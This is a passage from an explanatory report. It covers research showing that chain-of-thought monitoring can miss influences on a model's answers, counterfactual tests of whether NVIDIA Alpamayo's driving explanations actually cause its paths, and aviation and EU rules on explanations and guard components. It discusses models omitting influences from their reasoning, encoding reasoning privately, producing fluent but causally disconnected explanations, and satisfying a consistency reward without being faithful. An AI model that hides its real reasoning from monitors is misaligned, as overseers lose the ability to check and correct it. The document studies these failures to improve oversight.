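The case for limiting depth rests on the assumption that if a model needs its chain of thought, that chain of thought will reveal what matters. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using hard diagnostic problems and other tasks on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

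The researchers compared how often a model reached the right diagnosis with and without a detail in the record, such as the patient's sex, and applied the same correction for chance as OpenAI's intervention tests. In an invented example, the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it. At least 0.10/0.50 = 20% of its right answers then depend on that detail, so at least 20% of the chains of thought behind right answers should mention it. If only 1% do, the monitorability score is 0.01/0.20 = 0.05.

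To make sure that the model needed the chain and wasn't just rationalizing an answer it already had, the researchers kept only the cases in which it would have given the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time without one. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence.

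The influence may have been medically legitimate, since one of the tasks was diagnosing thyroid disease, which is more common in women. A doctor would still want to know about it. The method gives a rate over many chains, so it can't show that any particular chain left something out. It also relies on a language model to judge what the chains mentioned.

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure by noting that a model can need the chain to reach a diagnosis without needing it for the influence being monitored. For example, it might need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, then take account of the patient's sex in a single pass at the end. Monitoring also failed in a further experiment, designed so that the model could not process the influence separately from the chain. They expect monitoring to succeed when a model has to spend many consecutive passes on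 what the monitor is looking for, but this is still a hypothesis.

### What a limit would guarantee

If no method can solve a task in fewer than 50,000 sequential steps, a model with an opaque serial depth of 5,160 can't solve it without writing something along the way, whatever the model has learned. This guarantee is most useful against elaborate hidden planning, since complexity theorists widely believe that some planning problems have no shallow solution. For most tasks outside mathematics, though, nobody can prove that there is no shorter method.

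The guarantee also doesn't cover what the model writes. The necessary tokens could be in a private code, or could report the laboratory values and omit the patient's sex. The guarantee doesn't cover short computations either. Copying last month's dose or deferring to a misleading referral letter takes a small part of one pass, so any limit low enough to prevent either would also prevent the model from working.

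Depth measures the most reasoning that a model could leave unwritten, and DiffusionGemma seems to use little of that capacity. A high depth therefore doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. An examiner could respond to a jump in depth by repeating the monitorability tests, as Redwood suggests, without having to reject the model outright.

The figure would have to cover the whole system in use. If a hospital's assistant saved activations from a patient's visit and read them at that patient's next one, the stretch of unreadable reasoning could grow with every visit, even if each pass stayed within the limit. Copies of a model that exchange activations instead of text raise the same problem. An approval based on depth would have to specify the number of loops, the form of any stored memory and how the copies communicate, and would lapse if the developer changed any of them.

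## Alpamayo: a driving model that states its reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a short explanation of what a car should do next, then plan its path for about the next six seconds. An examiner can measure a planned path in metres, so it is easier to check against an explanation than a diagnosis is.

NVIDIA described the first model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and renamed it Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. It released Alpamayo 1.5 in March and the weights of the current version, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the current version has 34 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million explanations.

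In all three versions, a vision-language model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes the explanation. A second network, the action expert, then produces the path. The action expert reads the first model's stored activations for the images, the motion and the explanation, so it could plan a path without using the explanation.

### How NVIDIA built the explanations

NVIDIA's researchers found three faults in existing collections of driving explanations. Some explanations gave vague advice to be cautious, some cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some referred to events that had not happened yet. Their replacement, the Chain of Causation dataset, ties each explanation to a decision from a fixed list, such as yielding to a pedestrian or changing lanes.

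Human labellers work from a chosen moment in the video, usually half a second before the car starts to react. They watch the two seconds before that moment and list anything that might matter. Then they watch the six seconds after it to see what the car did. They choose the decision and explain it using only facts from their list. Another person checks each label, and auditors recheck 10% to 20% of them.

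Humans were to label about a tenth of the data. Models such as GPT-5 labeled the rest by a similar procedure. The researchers used GPT-5 to evaluate labels with true-or-false questions, and its evaluations matched human ones 92% of the time. In these evaluations, the structured explanations scored more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form ones.

This procedure keeps future events out of the explanations, but it doesn't record why the driver braked. Suppose a driver slowed to look for a parking space while a pedestrian happened to be standing at the kerb. A labeller would probably give the pedestrian as the reason. The model learns to write what a careful observer would infer, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have learned to explain addition from explanations written by people.

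### Rewarding agreement between text and motion

NVIDIA's researchers then used reinforcement learning, comparing several attempts at each scene. They combined three rewards:

- Reasoning quality: another model compares the explanation with the reference label and scores it from 0 to 5.
- Consistency: a program converts the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't or the program can't interpret the text.
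- Path quality: the path should stay close to the recorded driver's, avoid collisions and avoid sudden jerks.

They tested the rewards on a small version with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
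| Plus reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row is the most useful for an auditor. Rewarding the model for good explanations made its explanations read much better, but they matched the car's motion less often. The paper warns of "fluent but causally disconnected explanations".

The consistency reward fixed the mismatch, but a model can earn that reward by changing either the path or the text to match the other. The fall in path error suggests that the paths changed. Close encounters fell substantially only when the researchers also rewarded safe paths. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) still quotes a 37% improvement in consistency for the Alpamayo family, but that figure comes from this small model, and the released models have 10 to 34 billion parameters.

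Training on explanations also improved planning. On difficult scenes, the best of six proposed paths was on average 0.868 m from the recorded one, compared with 0.994 m for a model trained only on paths. The gain on ordinary scenes was about 5%. These gains don't show that the action expert uses the explanations, because learning to explain a scene could by itself improve the network's representation of it.

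The safety results are harder to interpret. The researchers ran 75 difficult scenarios in a simulator where other road users replay their recorded movements and don't react to the car. In the paper's original version, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, and the share with close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a change well within the margin of error. Later accounts, including NVIDIA's and the article *Training Cars to Reason*, give the larger reduction as the one in close encounters. Either way, the larger reduction is from about 13 scenarios to 8.

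NVIDIA's newer figures cover 913 scenarios. The original paper defines the simulator's score as the average distance in kilometres between such events. Alpamayo 1 scores 0.73, version 1.5 scores 1.37 and 2 Super scores 1.50, but the margins of error for the last two overlap.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 40 km/h, and the model writes "Slow down because a pedestrian is stepping out beside the van". The car slows. An investigator could take this sentence to support three different claims: that a pedestrian was stepping out, that slowing fits this reason, and that the pedestrian is why the car slowed. They can come apart:

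| What happened | Reason true of the scene | Motion fits the reason | Reason caused the motion | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car slowed for the pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The car slowed for the van, and a pedestrian was there | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| The model mistook a bin for a pedestrian, and the car slowed | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| A pedestrian was there, but the car kept its speed | Yes | No | No | 0 |

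The consistency score tests only whether the motion fits the stated reason. The reasoning grade compares the explanation with a label based on the video, so it partly tests whether the reason is true. Neither measure tests whether the reason caused the motion.

The second row is the dangerous one, because the car may fail to slow when a pedestrian steps out from behind a hedge. An examiner can test for this in a simulator by removing the pedestrian and the van separately. Suppose the car slows to 18 km/h with both present, 20 km/h with only the van, and 37 km/h with only the pedestrian. The van then causes nearly all of the slowing, regardless of the reason given in the sentence. Slowing for a van that might hide someone is sensible, but the car should also slow substantially for a visible pedestrian.

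### Changing the words and the scene

Researchers have tried both kinds of change on released driving models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, replaced the text that each of four models had written, kept the images the same, and measured how far the planned path moved. This is a driving version of the tests that edit a chain of thought. Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase:

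effect = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

They also blanked the cameras to see how far the path would move without any view of the road. These are the average effects for the two Alpamayo models they tested:

| Change | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.22 m | 0.005 m |
| Rewrite the decision, for example from right to left | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
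| Negate the decision | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Blank the cameras | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

For Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the explanation moved the path no more than rewording it did, but a false explanation moved it by over half a metre. The images seem to give the model enough information to plan its path, although misleading text can still lead it off course. The other two models, AutoVLA and ORION, were affected more by losing their text than by most changes in its meaning.

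Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and motion weak because the text edit with the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 had only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is a severe comparison, and the same edit moved the end of the path by about 2.1 m, more than the width of a typical car. A small effect also isn't necessarily a fault. If someone inserts "the path ahead is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text.

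The car's path can have the cause that the text names even if the path doesn't depend on the text. The pedestrian might cause the vision-language model to write the sentence and separately cause the action expert to brake. The explanation would then be accurate, like an attentive passenger's, but nothing would ensure that it stayed accurate in the next scene.

To test whether the explanations depended on the scene, Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the object that each explanation named and ran three of the models again. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the object, but the new path didn't always follow the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first proposed moving right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it proposed moving left because of another vehicle, yet its path stayed almost the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but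 don't report how often they occurred.

They also compared stated directions with unedited paths. When Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction was left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, because a car that moves left around an obstacle and then returns to its lane can end up on either side. The consistency reward scores the actions along the path, so it could give the same scenes a much higher score.

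Alpamayo 1.5 was more sensitive to meaning than the Alpamayo-R1 model in this study. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since only Alpamayo 1.5 had gone through it. But version 1.5 also has a newer vision-language model, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026), so the training may not be the whole explanation.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found even less influence. The study inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the paths stayed nearly identical as long as the models had either images or the car's recent motion. For Alpamayo 1.5, it found no measurable influence in any configuration and called the reasoning "functionally decorative". This conflicts with the half-metre shifts that Manalu and colleagues measured in the same model. Differences in how the two teams inserted the text, or in what they counted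 as an effect, might explain the conflict.

Manalu and colleagues also describe work by Song and colleagues, who trained their own driving models with and without different kinds of information. The models still planned well without written reasoning, and even without images, but they planned worse without the background information supplied as text. A model can therefore learn to plan without written reasoning, but these results don't show whether a model trained to write out its reasoning uses it.

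### What approval asks for

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted its first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems in two texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 sets uniform conditions for approving cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a basis for national rules, including in countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

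Both rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of organised procedures for finding and controlling risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists three kinds of testing for the global regulation (simulation, test tracks and real roads), followed by monitoring after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense because testing by mileage alone would require so many hours without failure.

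None of these accounts of the rules mentions a model's written reasoning as required evidence. The voluntary standard UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), also voluntary, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument. Both editions predate Alpamayo-R1, and neither appears to give special weight to a model's own explanations.

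A manufacturer could still include explanations in a safety case, but would have to justify how it used them. Suppose it claims that its car slows for pedestrians beside parked vans, and offers 500 logged explanations that mention a pedestrian. Those logs help to show that the model notices pedestrians. To show that pedestrians make the car slow, the manufacturer would need the simulator test that removes the pedestrian and the van separately, which would work equally well on a car that gave no explanations.

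In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. A later version could reasonably specify what a manufacturer must prove before it relies on a model's stated reasons.

### Debugging, incident review and misplaced trust

NVIDIA says that explanations make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable" for safety validation. The argument for them is strongest in debugging. In one example from the original paper, a model approached a construction site and described ordinary driving without mentioning the barriers. An engineer who reads that description knows where to start looking. In another example, the model wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but it planned a path in which the car stopped and never moved again. A program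 could search millions of scenes for such mismatches even if no one knew whether the text had caused the motion.

Writing the text also takes time. About 40 tokens took 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needed to produce a plan. At 50 km/h, a car travels about a metre in 70 milliseconds.

Explanations must meet a higher standard when investigators use them to review incidents. If an explanation doesn't mention the pedestrian in a collision, the model may have missed her, or it may have detected her and left her out. If the explanation does mention her, investigators may assume that the model responded properly and stop looking for another cause. They have good reason to keep looking, because in the experiment, explanations that were graded better matched the motion less often. They could test the explanation by rerunning the recorded scene without the pedestrian.

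They would also need to know which model wrote the explanation. NVIDIA drove a test car with Alpamayo-R1, but it now describes the Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in the cloud and that developers use to train smaller models for vehicles. If the smaller model produces only a path, the car's log will contain no explanation. After a crash, a developer could give the recorded video to the teacher and get a fluent explanation, but from a model that wasn't driving.

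## Aircraft certification: rules written for software whose every line has a reason

Aviation authorities have approved safety-critical software since the early 1980s by asking manufacturers to account for every line of it. The American standards body RTCA published the current standard, DO-178C, in 2011, and US and European regulators both accept it. The standard doesn't fit software that gets its behaviour from training, so the authorities are working out separate rules for trained networks.

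### How the severity of a failure sets the work

Before anyone writes the software, engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and grade the worst effect of each. The grade sets a target rate for the failure and a level for the software that could cause it:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Target, per flight hour | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
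|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major, such as injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No calculation needed | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | None | 0 | No requirement |

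An objective is something the manufacturer must show, for example that the tests cover every requirement. At Level A, someone other than the developer must check 30 of the 71 objectives.

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation in the regulators' advisory material. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total among them:

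10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

This target applies to each catastrophic failure from all causes, including worn parts and broken wires. DO-178C assigns no share of it to software, which fails because of mistakes present from the start. Nobody could run enough failure-free test hours to demonstrate such a rate, as the 3/n calculation showed. The standard instead requires more careful work as the consequences of failure get worse, on the assumption that careful work leaves fewer mistakes.

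### One requirement, from hazard to test

Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. In 1991, one deployed in flight on a Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died. Software that could cause such an accident is therefore Level A. A simplified requirement for it might read: "Deploy the reversers when, and only when, the pilot has selected reverse thrust and both main landing gears are carrying weight."

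A programmer turns this into one decision with three conditions: if reverse selected AND weight on left gear AND weight on right gear, then deploy. The engineers write tests from the requirement, without relying on the code:

| Test | Reverse selected | Weight on left gear | Weight on right gear | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deploy |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Stay stowed |
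| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Stay stowed |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Stay stowed |

Test 1 alone executes every statement, which would satisfy Level C. Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for Level B. Level A requires all four, because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If the programmer had typed OR between the two landing-gear conditions, tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 3 would fail because the reversers would deploy with weight on only one side. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

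A tool then reports any code that the tests didn't exercise, and the engineers have to explain it. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may have no purpose and need removing. They can therefore trace each requirement forwards to code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

None of this proves that the requirement was right. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 touched down on one main landing gear about nine seconds before the other. As specified, the software kept the thrust reversers stowed until both gears carried weight. The delay in slowing down contributed to a runway overrun that killed two people. Bloomfield and Rushby class the more recent 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS as system failures, in which components can each work as specified and still cause an accident together.

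### Where the trace breaks for a trained network

Now suppose a network must find other aircraft in camera images, with the requirement "report any aircraft within 3 km in clear daylight". Engineers train it on thousands of labelled images. The program that runs it consists of a few loops that multiply, add and set negative results to zero, and one image executes all of them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron plays some part in every output, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The check that exposed the mistyped OR would therefore pass regardless of what the network had learned.

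Engineers also cannot trace a requirement to the code that meets it. If the network misses a white glider against snow, there is no faulty line to correct. The engineers can add pictures of gliders and retrain it, but this changes many weights at once and may affect how it detects other aircraft. The training images also serve as part of the requirement, because they define in practice what counts as an aircraft. If they contain no gliders, the definition leaves gliders out, and there is no written record of the omission.

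DO-178C still works for the loops that run a neural network, but it requires code to be traceable to requirements, and individual learned weights are not. A reasoning model has the same difficulty because its chain of thought comes from the weights and can't replace code written to meet a requirement.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to take much of the evidence for certification from the data and training instead of the code, an approach it calls learning assurance. In 2021, the agency wrote that the main challenge was to guarantee that a system trained on a sample of data would generalise to data it had never seen (Aviation Today, 2021).

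According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, this means planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process, until the network meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. For the traffic detector, the steps might be:

1. Define the conditions in which it will work, such as the altitude, light and visibility.
2. Collect images that cover those conditions, check the labels, and set some images aside for testing.
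3. Train the network on the ground, and record enough to trace the finished version back to its data.
4. Measure its errors on the test images, and calculate a bound on its errors with new ones.
5. Install it on the aircraft's computer, and show that it still performs as it did after training.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which explains the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, says EASA treats the declared conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. The manufacturer can show that an output arose in conditions the network was built for, even though it can't say which rule produced that output.

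Step 4 is where the numbers become awkward. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, holds with 95% confidence for n independent test images:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

If the network misses aircraft in 1% of 10,000 images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so its true error rate is at most about 2.2%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images. The images would also have to be independent, and neighbouring frames of one video are not. A manufacturer can combine many frames and add other sensors, but these error rates are far from one failure in a billion hours.

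EASA's initial position reflects such limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency as accepting only applications whose trained components contain no Level A or B items. They attribute this to a lack of operational experience and accepted assurance techniques.

EASA also grades AI applications by how much is left for people to do, using four levels described in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, the system processes information in the background, with no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person who decides. At Level 2, it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3, it acts with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from DO-178C's letters. An assistant that only gives advice is at AI Level 1, but it would still be in the strictest software category if a pilot couldn't check the advice in time and an error could bring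 down the aircraft.

Under the latest guidance, according to the blog post, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could also have its required assurance lowered by one level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This idea is more debatable. It makes sense to count the accidents a system prevents, but the manufacturer would have to prove that benefit for a system whose rare failures are hard to measure. A mistaken estimate would reduce the scrutiny that might expose the mistake.

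### Explanations for crews, engineers and investigators

EASA defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It then distinguishes between the groups of people who need this information.

Crews need operational explainability, which a pilot has only seconds to use. For the traffic detector, this could be a box around the other aircraft on a display, with its distance and a warning if the camera's view is poor. Engineers and certifiers, who can spend weeks looking for a pattern in the errors, need development explainability, such as heatmaps of the parts of an image that affected a detection. The blog post includes accident investigators in this second group, but they also need recordings from the flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues list investigation as one purpose of EASA's data-recording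 provisions, alongside monitoring during use and the manufacturer's continuing safety assessment.

This is more useful than asking for an "explainable" system without saying who will use the explanation. The definition is also demanding because it concerns how the system produces its results, so an unfaithful chain of thought would fail it even if the written argument were sound. Where engineers can't fully understand a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

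### What the authorities have adopted so far

Most of this is still a proposal. EASA published its first set of detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* says that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at AI Levels 1 and 2, and that the group that worked on it included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and Amazon. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) says that comments closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, which would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

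The newest text from EASA (2026) is Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, dated 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. It extends the paper to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that draw inferences from explicit facts and rules) and Level 3 applications. The concept paper isn't binding, but it gives manufacturers an early view of future rules.

Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the first edition will cover only Levels C and D because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, listed the end of 2026. The standard still appears to be a draft.

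The FAA has moved more slowly towards general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, starting with low-risk uses. For now, it would approve only "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, and not "learning" systems, which continue to change. In one project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The function was Level D, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that it complied with existing rules. (One of the paper's three authors works for Collins.) The project is a useful precedent, but it offers little guidance on approving a network at Level A, because a pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation.

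The FAA also objects that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the finished network. The agency wants measurements such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The objection has some merit, because a good process can still produce a network with a dangerous gap, and an examiner has to test the network itself to find it.

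### Whether language models are in scope

EASA's exploratory guidance covers language models, but this is not a route to approving one for flight. Waller's 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, appear to list them as an example of hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with logic. According to the blog post, Proposed Issue 03 explicitly includes them and would allow off-the-shelf models only under strict limits on how critical their use is. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any task. EASA's September 2026 paper still groups language models with emerging technologies for discussion.

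A reasoning model would be harder to approve than the traffic detector. Reinforcement learning shapes much of its reasoning, and EASA's guidance has only just begun to address that kind of training. Its operating conditions are also hard to define. Engineers can describe a camera's conditions by altitude, light and visibility, but they have no comparable scales for every question a pilot might type. A manufacturer could reduce this problem by restricting the model to a fixed set of questions about one aircraft manual, but unusual wording could still take it outside the cases tested.

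The easiest route may be to use a language model as a tool on the ground. EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on unverified outputs, the tool would need qualification to match the risk. An engineer could therefore have a reasoning model draft the four reverser tests, then check them against the requirement without needing to know whether the model's chain of thought was faithful. The check would have to be full, because an engineer who only skims the tests might not notice that one is missing.

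### Guarding a component that nobody understands

Bloomfield and Rushby would place simpler components, which they call "guards", around a model. A guard monitors the model's behaviour during use and intervenes when necessary, so approval doesn't have to rest on understanding the model. Engineers can specify and verify the guard by conventional methods.

For example, a reasoning model might plan routes through mountains. Before the aircraft follows a route, a guard checks it against a terrain map and the aircraft's climbing ability. If any part of the route comes within 300 metres of the ground, the guard rejects it, and a conventional autopilot takes the aircraft up to an altitude known to be safe. The check doesn't depend on why the model chose the route, and it doesn't use the chain of thought.

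The calculation behind this arrangement is

rate of accidents = rate of dangerous routes × chance that the guard accepts a dangerous route

If the model proposes a dangerous route once in 1,000 hours, and the guard accepts one dangerous route in a million, there will be one accident in a billion hours. The system could therefore meet the target even if the model's own failure rate were a million times too high.

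But the second factor has to be measured on the routes the model actually gets wrong. Suppose the model and the guard use the same terrain map, and a ridge is missing from it. The model will tend to make mistakes exactly where the guard can't detect them, and the chance that the guard accepts those routes could be close to 1. Using separate maps and sensors reduces this risk.

Aviation practice already allows such designs. Under the system-level standard ARP4754, if two independent components must both fail to cause a catastrophe, one can be Level A and the other as low as Level C. In principle, a Level C network with a Level A guard could therefore be part of a critical function within EASA's present limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that EASA does not lower the required level just because a network is part of a larger system, so the manufacturer would have to prove that the guard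 is independent.

### When the guard has nothing safe to do

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their approach depends on well-defined safety requirements, because a guard can only catch failures that somebody has specified. "Stay 300 metres above the ground" is well defined in this sense, but "make the right diagnosis" isn't, because a program would need to be able to diagnose the patient to check it.

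Guards may also depend on AI for perception. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which usually requires another trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of guards that use different sensors and methods, ending in components that engineers can verify conventionally. This reduces reliance on any one network, but fog can still cause the layers to fail together.

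Deciding what to do after rejecting an output is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train, which can safely stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. Keeping the reversers stowed is safe in the air, but it was the wrong choice on the runway in Warsaw. If an aircraft is low on fuel and the weather is getting worse at both airports within reach, a guard can rule out a third airport that is too far away. But it can't determine which of the two is better, and rejecting both would leave the crew without a plan.

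Medicine has many cases like this. A guard can block a dose above a fixed limit, but if it blocks an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis, the delay may kill the patient. In such cases, approval still depends on evidence about the model, or on a person with the time and skill to decide without the model.

### What reasoning models could take from aviation

The practice of requiring more evidence where failure would do more harm would transfer easily to AI. The same reasoning model might draft appointment letters and recommend doses, so each use has to be graded separately. A hospital could check a sample of the letters and have a pharmacist recompute every dose. Konrad and colleagues also want each use to be approved separately. DO-178C goes further by specifying how much more work a dangerous use needs and which checks someone other than the developer must do. A hospital would have to develop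 its own scale, since aviation's figures come from decades of accident records.

Setting separate aims for explanations, as aviation does, would also help. The pharmacist needs the child's weight, the rule and the dose on one screen. An examiner deciding whether to approve the system needs the raw traces and the results of hint tests and of experiments that change the child's weight in the input.

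An investigator needs records from before the accident, because a model may reason differently if asked the same question again. The hospital would have to keep the model's exact version and settings, the prompt, everything the model received through tools, the raw trace and the answer. With many hosted models, the hospital could store the raw trace only in encrypted form, so its contract should require the provider to decrypt it for an investigation. Even if a misleading referral letter never appeared in the chain of thought, it would be in the record, and the investigator could rerun the case without the letter.

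## European law and technical standards: what must be explained, and to whom

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act puts detailed duties on high-risk systems, a category that covers some products, such as medical devices, and some uses, such as credit scoring. The provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the hospital, bank or other body that uses it. Four parts of the Act deal with explaining a system or its decisions, each to a different reader:

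| Part of the Act | Who receives the information | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Deployers | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" |
| Article 14, human oversight | The people who oversee the system in use | They must be able to "correctly interpret" its output |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Authorities and outside assessors | "the general logic of the AI system" |
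| Article 86, right to an explanation | People affected by a decision | "clear and meaningful explanations" |

None of these provisions mentions a chain of thought. Whether a raw trace or a summary would satisfy them depends on what the reader needs to do with it.

### Instructions, oversight and technical files

Article 13 is mostly about the instructions that come with a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't require every system to have that ability. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as one way to help meet the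 article's requirements.

A summary could help a pharmacist interpret a proposed dose. Forty pages of raw trace probably would not, and neither can replace the accuracy figures. Article 13 also requires the instructions to be "correct", which affects what a provider can claim about the displayed reasoning. If the manual says the model chose the dose because of that reasoning, but the model often copies last month's dose, the manual is wrong. A better manual might state that a second model writes the summary, and that in tests the summary failed to mention a misleading referral letter in 60% of the cases where the letter had changed the answer. Article 13 doesn't explicitly require anyone to run that test.

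Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. A pharmacist who sees the child's weight, the rule and the dose on one screen can check the dose without a trace. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis has no such quick check. The doctor might notice a false rule in the trace, but might also believe a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which is the over-reliance the article is meant to prevent. A provider that offers a trace as an oversight measure should therefore show that doctors catch more errors with it than without it.

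The technical documentation has to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices, its data and its test results. A trace describes one case, so neither a raw trace nor a summary of it could serve as the description of the general logic. Annex IV also requires an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers to interpret outputs. If one of those measures is a reasoning panel, the results of hint tests belong in the technical documentation, where an authority could read them.

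A company that builds a hospital product on a hosted model is the provider of that product, yet it may see only summaries of the model's reasoning. Article 25 requires it to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. It could ask for raw traces in that agreement, although the Act doesn't guarantee it will get them.

### New dates, and who checks compliance

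Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product safety laws in section A of Annex I. Article 50's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but they concern other matters, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine and labelling deepfakes.

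Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone has to assess whether it conforms to the Act. For some systems this must be a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the work:

| System | Who assesses it | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
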